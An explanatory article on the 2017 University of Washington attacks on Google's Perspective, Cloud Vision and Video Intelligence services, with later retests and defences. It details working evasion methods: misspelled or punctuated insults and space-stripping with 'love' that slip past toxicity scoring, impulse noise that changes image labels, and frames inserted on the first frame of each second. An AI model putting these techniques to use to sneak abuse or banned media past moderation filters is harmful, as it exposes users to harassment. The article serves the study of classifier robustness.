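# Radha Poovendran's 2017 attacks on Google's Perspective, Cloud Vision and Video Intelligence APIs

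## The three Google services and the idea of fooling a classifier

In 2017 the Network Security Lab at the University of Washington posted four papers showing that an outsider could make Google's public machine-learning services give wrong answers. Radha Poovendran, an electrical engineer, directed the lab, and the doctoral student Hossein Hosseini was lead author of all four. The services were Perspective, which rates online comments for rudeness; Cloud Vision, which labels photographs; and Cloud Video Intelligence, which labels videos. Perspective gave misspelled insults low ratings, and Cloud Vision gave noisy photographs unrelated labels. When the researchers inserted an unrelated image into a video every second or two, Cloud Video Intelligence returned labels only for that image.

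Each service is an application programming interface (API). Another program sends it an input over the internet and gets back an answer, such as a score or a label. Each service uses a classifier, a model that has learned from examples how to sort or score new inputs.

### What the services did in early 2017

Google and Jigsaw, both owned by Alphabet, launched Perspective on 23 February 2017. It grew out of a research effort that Jigsaw had started with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, according to Jigsaw's *Conversation AI* page. Perspective gives each comment a toxicity score, expressed as a percentage. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) quotes the definition of "toxic" as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. According to Google's launch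 post, *When computers learn to swear*, the score reflects how similar a comment is to ones that people had called toxic. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that a comment does more harm.

Accounts of the training data differ. Hosseini and colleagues write that the developers took millions of comments from several publishers and had panels of ten people rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Google puts the number of labelled comments in the hundreds of thousands. Both may be right, since the panels may have rated only part of what Jigsaw collected. Before the launch, SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that Conversation AI had 17 million New York Times comments and 130,000 snippets of Wikimedia discussion.

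Google meant Perspective for publishers and platforms. A publisher could use the scores to flag comments for moderators, let readers sort comments, or show commenters their own score as they typed. The New York Times, an early tester, had a team that read about 11,000 comments a day before posting them, and it could open comments on only a tenth of its articles. Roberts (2017), in *Check Out Alphabet’s New Tool to Weed Out the ‘Toxic’ Abuse*, names Wikipedia, The Economist and The Guardian as the other first partners.

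Cloud Vision was older than Perspective. *Google Cloud Vision API enters Beta, open to all to try!* (Ramanathan, 2016) announced the public test version in February 2016, and the full release came that April, although the lab's papers call the service recent and Hosseini later dated it to 2017. It names objects in a picture ("sushi", "sports car"), reads printed text, finds faces and estimates their emotions. *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* (Robinson, 2016) explains that the service also rates each picture for adult, violent, medical and spoof content on a five-step scale from very unlikely to very likely, and the customer decides which ratings require human review. PhotoFy, a photo-editing app, was using it to moderate more than 150,000 pictures a day. By March 2017 customers had run over a billion images through Cloud Vision, so the lab was testing an established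 product, whereas Google described Perspective as "early-stage".

Cloud Video Intelligence was still new at the time of the attacks. Li (2017), in *Announcing Google Cloud Video Intelligence API, and more Cloud Machine Learning updates*, introduced it on 8 March 2017 as a private beta, a trial version for selected customers. It labels the video as a whole, detects where each shot (a continuous scene) begins and ends, and labels each shot. A search for "tiger" would then find every shot with a tiger in it. Li offered the service to large media organisations and consumer technology companies that needed to build catalogues or manage users' uploads. The announcement does not mention blocking illegal films. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) suggest that use in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, which gives YouTube and Facebook as examples of platforms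 that have to screen uploads. The motive for an attack is therefore clearer for Perspective and Cloud Vision, which customers already used or planned to use as filters, than for the video service.

### Adversarial examples

*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that causes a classifier to output a different label while a human observer would still recognise the original content. The human observer is part of the definition because a wrong label is no surprise if a dog in a photograph has been blotted out, and "cat" is the correct label if the dog has been repainted as a cat. Perspective gives a score instead of a label, so the lab adapted the definition for text to require that the altered comment contain the same abusive language but get a significantly lower toxicity score.

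The longest of the four papers puts the attacker's task in symbols. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, write it as

find X* such that F(X*) = y* and ‖X − X*‖ ≤ ε.

Here X is the original video, X* the altered one, F the service and y* the answer the attacker wants. The double bars stand for the amount of change, and ε is the largest change at which a viewer could still perceive the original content. This describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so F(X*) only has to differ from F(X), which is easier to achieve. The photograph experiments were untargeted.

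Hosseini and colleagues set a separate limit for each kind of tampering, rather than a single ε for all of them. Noise added to a frame had to stay within a conventional limit for picture quality, unless it affected only about one frame a second. Inserted images had to be rare. An inserted image has nothing in common with the frames around it, so the change is small only as a share of the video, one frame in 25 at a usual frame rate.

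Security researchers call the use of such inputs evasion, in which the attacker changes what goes into a trained model. In *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, a doctoral dissertation that collects this work, Hosseini (2019) treats evasion as the main threat to a model after training.

An attacker finds adversarial examples by trying changes and keeping those that make the classifier answer wrongly, which distinguishes them from accidental damage such as camera noise and typing errors. Perspective handled random misspellings of insults somewhat better than the ones the researchers selected. The distinction is less clear for Cloud Vision, because the researchers drew the noise at random and chose only how much to add, raising the amount until the labels failed. Hosseini and colleagues still count the results as adversarial examples, and they think the randomness makes the attack more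 serious because the attacker has nothing to compute. The image result is as much about ordinary reliability as about security, since an ordinary photograph with equally bad noise could fail in the same way, and they mention the case of a driverless car in the rain.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds false samples to a model's training data, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model makes errors on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Perspective may have been vulnerable because its web page let visitors submit corrections to its scores, and Google's launch post said that the system could improve from users' corrections. Hosseini and colleagues pointed out the risk but did not test a poisoning attack.

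The lab sent Google's services the kind of input they are designed to receive and read the answers they give to everyone. It did not steal a password or exploit a software flaw to gain access, and the papers on images and video state that the attacks worked without compromising the system. Finding and patching a flawed line of code, the usual remedy for a break-in, does not work well here because the fault lies in what the model has learned or in which parts of the input it processes.

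These ideas predated 2017. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues asked what an adversary could do to a system that learns from data. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that fool a classifier, which they made by changing images too slightly for people to see. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues fooled models they could only query by building a substitute model and reusing the inputs that fooled it. The Washington lab attacked three Google services with much cruder changes and without building substitute models.

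### Why a demonstration page is enough

A black-box attacker can send inputs and read outputs but knows nothing about the model or its training data, and so has to experiment. A white-box attacker knows something of the model's inner workings and, with full knowledge, can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. Hosseini and colleagues stress that they knew less than earlier black-box attackers, since they did not even know which labels the video service could return. Their lack of knowledge about Perspective was partly by choice, because its developers had published experiments, models and research data that the attack did not use.

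Each of the three services had a public demonstration page, and the lab ran its experiments there. Websites had to ask Jigsaw for access to the Perspective API itself, and Video Intelligence was still in private beta, though anyone could run a video from Google's cloud storage through its demonstration page. An attacker can search for a successful change using only such a page, by entering a phrase, noting the score, altering a letter and entering it again. Because the score is a number, the attacker can tell that a change is working if the score falls from, say, 84% to 60%. A bare "accepted" or "rejected" would not show this partial progress.

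Finding errors in Perspective took no expertise. On launch day Roberts typed "nice work, libtard" into the Perspective page and got a score of 4%, and the next day MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) reported erratic scores for a series of phrases. These errors, found by typing in new phrases, mostly reflected gaps in what the model had learned. Poovendran's lab disguised phrases that Perspective already scored as toxic, which makes its examples adversarial in the strict sense.

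Applying results from the demonstration page to a working website assumes that both run the same model, which seems likely, though the papers include no test of this. A troll on a live site would not normally see the toxicity score, but would if publishers followed Google's suggestion to show it to commenters as they type. Even without the score, a troll could rehearse on the public page first.

### Who decides what a person still sees

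The definition of an adversarial example depends on a human observer. In these four papers, the authors are the observers, and none of the papers reports a test with human subjects.

Anyone who reads English can see what "idiiot" means, so the text attack hardly needs testing on human readers. For photographs, Hosseini and colleagues call the objects in the noisy pictures "easily recognizable" and print several of them, so readers can judge those. But the experiments covered 100 pictures of objects and scenes and 40 of faces, and nobody asked volunteers to name what was in the rest. Hosseini and colleagues also argue that human vision smooths over fine speckle, but their support for this concerns images "slightly corrupted by noise", and some of their pictures had noise in a third of their pixel values.

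For video, the definition requires only that viewers can still follow the original film, which is very probable when 24 of every 25 frames are untouched. Whether viewers would notice the tampering is a separate question. Hosseini and colleagues argue that they would not, citing research that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in an image. A single frame lasts 40 milliseconds at 25 frames per second, which they reason is too short to understand. But their own reference list includes a 2014 paper by Mary Potter and colleagues, *Detecting Meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per Picture*, which found that people could pick out a picture from a rapid series at better than chance even when each one lasted 13 milliseconds. A car flashed once a second during a wildlife film might well catch the eye, and only a test with viewers could show how often.

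### The lab and the four papers

Poovendran founded the Network Security Lab in 2001, according to *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Tool for Image Analysis* (2017), a news release from the University of Washington's electrical engineering department, which Poovendran also chaired. The lab usually studied the security of critical networks and had recently added machine learning. The university said at the time that Poovendran was lead investigator on a new research grant, a significant part of which concerned attacks on machine learning. The Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work on Google's services.

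Hosseini and Poovendran co-wrote all four papers. Sreeram Kannan and Baosen Zhang, both assistant professors in the department, co-wrote the Perspective paper with them. Baicen Xiao, another doctoral student, co-wrote the other three, and Andrew Clark of Worcester Polytechnic Institute joined for the longer video study.

| Paper | Tested (2017) | Posted (2017) | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|
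| Hosseini and colleagues on Perspective | 24 February | 27 February | None; it stayed a preprint |
| Hosseini and colleagues on video, first paper | 24 March | Late March | CVPR workshop, July 2017 |
| Hosseini and colleagues on Cloud Vision | 7 April | April | ICMLA, December 2017 |
| Hosseini and colleagues on video, longer study | April | August | Workshop at CCS, October 2017 |

The lab tested Perspective the day after its launch and the video service 16 days after Google announced it. The first video paper appeared at CVF's 2017 workshop *The Bright and Dark Sides of Computer Vision*, part of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Hosseini and colleagues published the longer study at a workshop on multimedia privacy and security in Dallas, part of the computer security conference CCS, and presented the Cloud Vision paper at ICMLA, a machine-learning applications conference, in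 Cancun.

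## How misspelled insults got past Perspective, and how Jigsaw responded

Perspective's website offered sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took nine of the insulting ones, which scored between 79% and 91%, and altered the offending words by hand. They put a dot between two letters, put spaces between all the letters, doubled a letter or swapped two. They changed only one word in most of the comments.

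None of the altered comments scored above 20%. The table shows four of the nine, along with the results of a second test in which the researchers kept the original spelling and added "not".

| Comment | Original score | Misspelled | With "not" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you think differently you're an idiot" (end of a comment on climate change) | 84% | 20% ("idiiot") | 73% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | 86% | 2% ("st.upid") | 74% |
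| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | 13% ("mo.ron") | 65% |
| Average of all nine | 85% | 14% | 76% |

The misspellings probably worked because Perspective's model processed text as whole words. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, describe it as a neural network with a vocabulary of about 300,000 words, which is unlikely to have included "st.upid". The model would then have scored the comment on its other words, which were often harmless. Hosseini and colleagues also found that most misspelled and random words got the same score, 34%, as expected from a model that can't tell unfamiliar words apart. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because random misspellings didn't work as well as the chosen ones.

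A change that worked in one comment tended to work in others, which the researchers call transfer. For example, they used "st.upid" in two of the nine comments, which scored 2% and 11%. A troll could therefore compile a dictionary with a tested misspelling for every insult and stop experimenting. It is unclear how reliable the dictionary would be, because Hosseini and colleagues write only that a change is "likely" to carry over and give no figures. The University of Washington left out "likely" in its news release.

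### "You're not an idiot"

In the university's release, Hosseini named two measures of any filter, whether it blocks spam or toxic speech: missed detections (abuse it lets through) and false alarms (harmless comments it flags). The misspellings produced missed detections, while the comments with "not" produced false alarms, since "you're not an idiot" still scored 73%.

Because of these false alarms, a publisher could not solve the problem by lowering the score at which it blocks a comment. A cutoff of 79%, just low enough to block all nine original insults, would also block four of the nine negated comments. To catch every misspelled insult as well, the publisher would have to lower the cutoff to 2%, which would block ordinary conversation.

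Some of the negated comments, such as "Will not screw you trump supporters", are ones few people would write. But MIT Technology Review independently found the same pattern on the same day with more natural sentences. "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat" scored 79%, while the far more hostile "Few Muslims are not a terrorist threat" scored 60%. Adding "not" seems to have lowered the score regardless of its effect on the meaning.

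### What nine comments can prove

Nine comments is a very small sample, and the researchers chose them. Their table of misspellings contains only successes, and they don't report how many alterations they tried first or how many queries each success took, so a success rate can't be calculated from the paper. They also conclude that Perspective has a "high false alarm rate", but they base this on nine sentences made by adding "not" to insults and didn't measure how often Perspective flagged ordinary harmless comments.

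The researchers may have understated the problem in one respect, because they deliberately varied the type of error instead of searching for the most effective one. A more persistent attacker might have got even lower scores. The test is good evidence that a person with no special knowledge could get an insult past Perspective, but it is very little help in estimating how much abuse would have got through on a real website.

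### Three defences and their costs

Hosseini and colleagues suggest adding correctly labeled misspelled insults to the training data, a method called adversarial training, but they doubt that anyone could cover every variant of every word. They also suggest running a spell checker before the model scores a comment, and warn that this may increase false alarms. They don't explain why, but a checker that turns "idiiot" into "idiot" could presumably also turn an unfamiliar surname into an insult.

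Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), a group at Aalto University in Finland, later tested adversarial training and spell checking on other detectors. Their paper, *All You Need is "Love"*, reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed detections and false alarms. When they swapped letters in hateful tweets, the score of a neural network trained to spot racism and sexism fell from 0.76 to 0.27. Adversarial training brought it back to 0.67, and a spell checker to 0.68. For the same type of network trained on a smaller set of tweets, about refugees and Muslims, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.23, and the spell checker raised it only to 0.43. When the group deleted all the spaces between words, both networks scored zero, with or without adversarial training.

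The remaining suggestion is to block users temporarily after several of their comments fail the filter, since an attacker has to experiment. This has drawbacks that Hosseini and colleagues don't mention. A troll could rehearse on Perspective's public page, where the website has no record of failed attempts, or use a ready-made dictionary of misspellings and need little experimentation. Blocking also makes false alarms more harmful, because someone whose harmless comments are repeatedly flagged, such as those telling people they are not idiots, could lose access to the discussion.

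### Jigsaw's reply

Ars Technica obtained a statement from CJ Adams, Perspective's product manager at Jigsaw, and other outlets reported it. Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* has the fullest version. Adams said it was "great to see research like this" and invited academics to help Jigsaw find and fix the model's shortcomings. He agreed that Perspective could only detect patterns similar to toxic comments it had already seen, and described it as "still a very early-stage technology". He also repeated Google's point that users' corrections would improve the model. Engadget remarked that sites like its own would probably wait before using Perspective on their comments.

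In the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*, Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, called these typical language-processing problems and expected Jigsaw to start training on adversarial examples. Like Adams, he looked to more training data, a remedy that Hosseini and colleagues thought could never be complete. The lab had also pointed out that corrections from the public could be used to poison the training data.

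Jigsaw defended Perspective as "early-stage", and it had not hidden the model's weaknesses. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) cites a March 2017 article in The Register, which reported that the project's own code pages advised against using Perspective for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". The New York Times, the best-known early user, planned to have Perspective flag comments for its human moderators, who would make the decisions.

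Human moderators can correct false alarms, since a moderator who reads "you're not an idiot" will approve it. They help much less with missed detections, because a comment with a low score may never reach them. In June 2017 the Times began using the system on live articles, and moderators could set a rule that published every comment scoring between 0 and 20%, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation, is aiming* (2017). All nine of the misspelled insults had scored in that range. Some sections of the paper might switch entirely to automatic moderation.

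The scores are not strictly comparable because the Times used a modified version of Perspective called Moderator, trained on its own editors' decisions to estimate how likely they were to reject a comment. Most comments probably still went to a person at first, since Digital Trends reported that Moderator was approving only around 20% of them. But Moderator was meant to let the Times handle more comments than people could read. Poynter (2017) reported that the Times was opening 25% of its articles to comments, with a target of 80%, and Adams (2018), in the *New York Times*, wrote that it had tripled the number of articles with comments.

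I doubt this did the Times much harm. MIT Technology Review thought the newspaper had no real abuse problem and mainly wanted to find its best comments.

 A site with determined trolls and few moderators had more to worry about.

### Later versions of Perspective

By August 2018 the nine misspellings had mostly stopped working. Gröndahl and colleagues tested the same altered comments and got scores between 38% and 94%, with an average of 72%, up from 14%. They concluded that Jigsaw had updated the model. The repair was incomplete, since the correctly spelled versions now averaged 94%, and the "st.upid" comment scored 38%, just under the 40% limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic". It may also have been narrow, since the nine comments had been in the news and their higher scores don't show that Perspective could handle new misspellings.

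Other alterations still worked. When Gröndahl and colleagues deleted the spaces from each of the nine comments and added the word "love", all nine scored 37% or less. Aalto University's *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for 'love'* gives a short example, "Ihateyou love". A long comment without spaces is harder to read than "idiiot", but a patient reader can still understand it. AlgorithmWatch later reported in *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* that light misspellings and inserted punctuation, such as "id·iots", still lowered scores sharply.

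Jigsaw's redesign addressed the likely cause. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with no fixed vocabulary. It reads a comment as a sequence of bytes, roughly one letter at a time in English, and learns how to group them. "Idiiot" then shares most of its letters with "idiot", whereas a word-based model might treat it as an unknown word.

To test this, Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments at random with look-alikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". They compared the new model with the existing Perspective and two other language models, none of which had been trained on such text. All four did about equally well on clean text. The new model did best at every replacement level from 10% to 50% of letters, though all four got worse as the share rose. After extra training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, the new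 model fully recovered its performance on clean text.

Random replacement is probably an easier test than a human attacker. The Washington lab's own experience with random misspellings suggests this, and Lees and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't represent realistic attacks. When the new model launched in December 2021, it served ten newly added languages, but English stayed on an older model unless developers chose an experimental setting. There is no direct evidence that the 2017 Washington paper prompted the redesign. Lees and colleagues don't cite it, though they do cite Gröndahl and colleagues on deliberate misspelling.

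Kahu and Ahuja also retried the Washington lab's altered comments and report that the comments now got high scores, though they don't say when they ran the test. They had more success with their own alterations, including look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible spaces. In tests on Perspective and an open-source detector called HateSonar, their best method got 86.8% of hateful text past detection. Perspective returned no score for some of the heavily altered tweets, only a message that it needed more training data for "this language".

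### Words and meanings

Negation proved harder to fix than misspelling. When Alexiou and Mertoguno retested the climate comment ending in "not an idiot", apparently around 2022, it scored 80%, slightly worse than the 73% it scored in 2017. They then took 800 comments from Jigsaw's public data and inserted "not" before the most toxic words. Perspective scored only 0.3% of these comments below 50%, the threshold the pair used for a harmless comment. That figure overstates the failure, because adding "not" to an abusive comment doesn't always make it harmless.

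Their remedy is a set of rules around the model. A program splits the comment into negated and other segments and gets a toxicity score *s* for each. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the program replaces *s* with 1 − *s*. It then averages the scores, weighting each by its segment's share of the words. This lowered the climate comment's score from 0.80 to 0.107, but most of the drop came from the averaging, which alone gave 0.198. That is worrying in a filter, because averaging by length could also lower the score of a long comment that contains a real insult.

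In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested the same weakness with abuse that contains no rude words. Their benchmark, SASS, has 250 handwritten examples in ten categories, such as sarcasm, blackmail and sexual harassment. "No one should live without water, electricity and schooling. Except for poor people" scored 10.8% for toxicity, while "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" scored 67.2%. Perspective also rated all 18 harmless examples with swear words as toxic.

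Perspective's overall F1 score was 0.08, but this isn't strong evidence of how well it performs in general, because the researchers kept 15 of the 25 examples in each category for scoring below 50% on Perspective and supplied the human ratings themselves. On a random sample from an existing hate-speech benchmark, Perspective scored 0.48, close to the 0.52 of GPT-3, a general language model that had seen only a few examples of the task. The individual failures are still informative because they show that someone can be cruel on a moderated site by using polite language, without misspelling anything.

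### Closure

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers users no direct help moving to another tool.

Repeating the 2017 test was already impossible. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a full record of changes or letting users stay on a fixed version. They describe an earlier study in which rescoring a widely used set of prompts with a later version of Perspective cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The score for the "idiiot" comment rose from 20% in 2017 to 94% in 2018, but outsiders can't tell which update was responsible or whether Jigsaw meant it to fix misspellings. The original scores are known only from what Hosseini and colleagues recorded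 on a single day.

After Perspective shuts down, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to test new misspellings on it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will help researchers compare other detectors with it. But those scores come from the service's final period, and an attacker needs to change a comment and see how its score changes. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the models. If the release included the February 2017 version, researchers could finally measure how often misspelled insults got through.

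## How noise misled Cloud Vision and inserted frames misled Video Intelligence

Cloud Vision took much heavier tampering than Perspective, where one doubled letter could be enough. The researchers mainly used impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, which can also occur when a camera takes or transmits a picture. A colour photograph stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), and each value runs from 0, the darkest, to 255, the brightest. Impulse noise pushes some of these values to one extreme or the other and leaves the rest alone. If x is the original value and x̃ the noisy one, then

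x̃ = 0 with probability p/2
x̃ = x with probability 1 − p
x̃ = 255 with probability p/2

The noise density, p, is the share of values that the noise replaces.

Hosseini and colleagues first recorded the service's output for the clean picture. They then added noise at a density of 5% and raised the density by 5 percentage points at a time until every label was wrong. For portraits, they stopped when the service no longer detected the face, and for pictures of text, they stopped when it no longer recognized any words.

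On 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, the researchers needed an average noise density of 14.25% to change Cloud Vision's label, and 35% was enough for all of them. A teapot became "biology" at 10%, a house became "ecosystem" at 15% and an airplane became "bird" at 20%. The researchers raised the density 5 percentage points at a time, so they needed fewer than three noisy versions per picture on average and never more than seven.

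Faces were harder to hide, with the 40 portraits, half of women and half of men, needing an average noise density of 23.8%. For text, the researchers show only one picture, whose words the service could no longer read at 35%, and don't say how many others they tested. Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount, gave similar results, but they published no figures for it.

Hosseini and colleagues also don't explain how they decided that a label was wrong. When they added 10% noise to a picture of a gazelle, Cloud Vision dropped "mammal", "gazelle" and six other labels, and returned "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower" instead. They count all four as unrelated to the original labels, though "ecosystem" arguably fits a picture of a wild antelope. Even so, a search for gazelles based on the new labels would have missed the picture.

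A bigger gap is that Poovendran's team warns that noise could get inappropriate pictures past a filter but reports no test of this. Their experiments covered labels, faces and text, but a moderator would rely on Cloud Vision's separate ratings for adult and violent content. Noise may well mislead those ratings too, but results such as a gazelle picture losing its correct label don't prove it.

### Was the noise small?

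Most research on adversarial images uses computed changes. A white-box attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would push the model towards an error, then shifts every value slightly in that direction. Each change is too small to see, but their effects add up. Much of random noise doesn't push the model towards an error, so the noise has to be far stronger to have the same effect.

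In April 2017, the University of Washington's electrical engineering department announced that "a small amount of noise" could deceive Cloud Vision. The paper's phrase, "sufficient noise", is more accurate. The noise can alter any of a pixel's three values, so a density of 14.25% damages about 37% of the pixels, and a density of 35% damages about 73%.

The paper's measure of picture quality leads to the same conclusion. This is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible value with the average squared error:

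PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

A higher PSNR is better, and Hosseini and colleagues give 20 to 40 decibels as the typical range. They use it only for the pictures they repaired, but it can also be calculated for the noisy ones. Impulse noise does the least damage to a mid-grey picture, where each corrupted value changes by half the full range. In that best case, the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(4/p), where p is the noise density, or about 14.5 decibels at the average density of 14.25%. Even at 5%, the density the researchers started with, it is only about 19 decibels.

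People can still recognise the teapot in the printed examples despite the low PSNR, but anyone who looked at the picture would see that something was wrong with it. The attack therefore threatens a filter that works without human review, and is of limited use to someone who wants to share a good copy of a banned picture.

### Filtering out the noise

Hosseini and colleagues also tested filtering the noisy pictures before sending them to Cloud Vision as a defence. For impulse noise they used a filter that Hosseini had helped design in 2015, which repairs damaged pixel values with a weighted average of their neighbours. For Gaussian noise they used a low-pass filter, which smooths out fine detail. Cloud Vision then returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. For the gazelle picture it returned all eight original labels, each within one percentage point of its original confidence score.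 It also detected the faces and read the text again.

Google could have added a filter like this without retraining its models. But the test was easy, because the researchers matched each filter to the noise they had added, and Google would not know in advance which kind an attacker would choose. Impulse noise is also unusually easy to remove, because the damaged values are all exactly 0 or 255 and usually stand out from their neighbours. Changes computed to fool a model do not show up this way. The researchers wanted a filter that would not harm the labels of clean pictures, but they report no results for filtered clean pictures.

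### One frame in 50

For the first video paper, in March 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took three sample films from the service's demonstration page: one about animals, one called "GoogleFiber" and one about the primatologist Jane Goodall. They inserted one of four pictures into each film every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at 25 frames a second. The table shows the top video label for each combination and its confidence score.

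| Inserted picture | Animals | GoogleFiber | Jane Goodall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Audi, 98% | Audi, 98% | Audi, 98% |
| Building | Building, 89% | Classical architecture, 95% | Classical architecture, 95% |
| Plate of food | Pasta, 99% | Noodle, 99% | Pasta, 99% |
| Laptop | Laptop, 91% | Laptop, 91% | Laptop, 91% |

Video Intelligence gave the unaltered animal film labels such as "wildlife" and "zoo". It gave none of the original labels to any of the altered films. To change the label of every shot as well, the researchers had to insert the picture once a second.

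In the table, the car scored 98% and the laptop 91% in all three films. The attack may have worked because the rest of the film didn't affect these scores. The March paper doesn't explain why it worked, and mentions only that the pictures had to go "in appropriate places".

### Why it worked

In the longer study, posted in August, Hosseini and colleagues found the explanation. They first sent the service the same video several times and got identical labels and confidence scores. This meant the service wasn't choosing frames at random, so they could look for a fixed pattern.

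They then made a one-minute film in which every frame was the same picture of a building. All its labels described buildings. When they replaced the first frame of each second with a picture of a car, all the labels described cars. When they instead replaced the second frame of each second, or any one later frame, the labels described buildings again. They got the same results with videos of different lengths, frame rates, quality and compression formats.

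The service therefore labelled videos from the first frame of each second. In a one-minute video at 25 frames a second, it based its labels on 60 frames and used the other 1,440 to find where shots began. With a car in the second frame of every second, it reported 60 shots, because each car interrupted the footage of the building, but it gave all 60 building labels.

The inserted frames exploited a flaw in sampling more than in image recognition. The service labeled the Audi correctly but skipped most of the animal frames. An attacker could replace the first frame of every second with the matching frame of another film, and the two films would get the same labels despite sharing only one frame in 25. The service also did not analyze sound, so it would have missed illegal audio over harmless pictures.

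Sampling can't be the whole explanation. With one picture inserted every two seconds, half the frames that the service read still came from the original film, yet none of its video labels described that film. Hosseini and colleagues don't discuss this. The service may have favoured labels that kept recurring with high confidence. If so, the same car appearing 30 times a minute would outrank a changing series of animals. When the researchers inserted the picture less often, some films got a mixture of labels.

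Two variations on the attack do suggest a weakness in recognition. In one, the researchers replaced the sampled frames with a blend of 25% car image and 75% original frame, and the service still returned only car labels. In the other, they added 5% impulse noise to the first frame of each second, and the service returned entirely irrelevant labels. The 5% density is about a third of the average they had needed for photographs. They don't report how many videos they used for either variation.

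However, Video Intelligence withstood videos made of standard adversarial examples. Video compression may have helped, since Hosseini and colleagues expect it to remove such fine changes. They report the result in a one-sentence footnote, without saying how they made the examples or how many they tried, so it is weak evidence that the underlying model was robust.

They also attacked shot detection. They built their own detector, which reports a new shot when the mix of light and dark pixels changes sharply between two frames, and found that it mostly agreed with Google's. They then averaged the frames around each cut with neighbouring frames until their detector missed the cut. Google's service missed the cuts too, and reported each of the three sample films as a single shot. Conversely, brightening one frame of the building film by 10 steps out of 255 made the service report a shot change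 that wasn't there.

### Choosing frames at random

The obvious defence is to still read one frame a second, but choose it at random. Suppose an attacker replaces one frame in every 25 of a video that runs at 25 frames per second. If the attacker knows which frames a fixed sampler reads, all 60 frames it reads in a minute can be inserted ones. A random sampler has a 1 in 25 chance of picking the inserted frame each second, so it reads about 2.4 of them a minute on average (60 × 1/25). It still has a 91% chance of reading at least one in that minute, but genuine frames far outnumber inserted ones in the sample.

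Hosseini and colleagues couldn't change Google's sampler, so they tested the defence indirectly. The service still sampled the first frame of each second, but they put the foreign frames in random positions, which gives the same chance of sampling a foreign frame as random sampling would. They also replaced two frames a second instead of one, so the service would sample about 4.8 foreign frames a minute. The labels stayed mostly the same as for the original video, and none of them described the inserted picture.

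The paper doesn't give the number of videos in this test, but the arithmetic makes the result believable. An attacker could respond by replacing more frames, but to reach the half share that worked against the fixed sampler, they would have to replace about 12 frames in every 25, which viewers would notice.

With random sampling, the same video can get different labels on different days. Hosseini and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the algorithm harder for an attacker to work out, but it could be a drawback for a media company that uses the service to catalogue its archive.

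### Press coverage

The video attack became news while Google was under pressure because advertisements for large brands had appeared beside racist videos on YouTube. Google was promising to use more AI to deal with the problem. Quartz's *Artificial intelligence used by Google to scan videos could easily be tricked* linked the attack to YouTube and at first reported incorrectly that YouTube used the algorithms behind the Video Intelligence API. Quartz later corrected this. YouTube had separate algorithms, and it was unknown whether the attack would work on them. Marketing Dive also reported that no Google product was using the API.

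The correction makes the attack much less alarming, since it leaves no evidence that anyone could have used it to get a banned film onto YouTube. Quartz also noted that the researchers didn't know why their attack worked, which was true until the August study.

Motherboard opened its article with the pasta example from the Jane Goodall film. UW ECE lists about 30 outlets that covered the story, including The Register. Google did not respond to Quartz's request for comment, or to Motherboard's in time for publication, but Jigsaw had responded to the Perspective paper.

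### Later tests of Cloud Vision

Researchers have since tested Cloud Vision with other kinds of changes to images, so their results don't show whether Google ever added a noise filter.

In December 2017, a group of MIT students called LabSix got Cloud Vision to label a picture of four machine guns as probably a helicopter. Morris (2017), in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, reported that people could not see the changes. IEEE Spectrum's *Hacked Dog Pics Can Play Tricks on Computer Vision AI* explains that LabSix treated the service as a black box, as the Washington lab had. This result was more serious for anyone using Cloud Vision as a filter, because the altered picture still looked normal. MIT CSAIL's *Fooling Google's image-recognition AI 1000x faster* gives the example of a vengeful former boyfriend getting private photographs past Facebook's filters,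 a purpose for which pictures full of specks would be much less useful.

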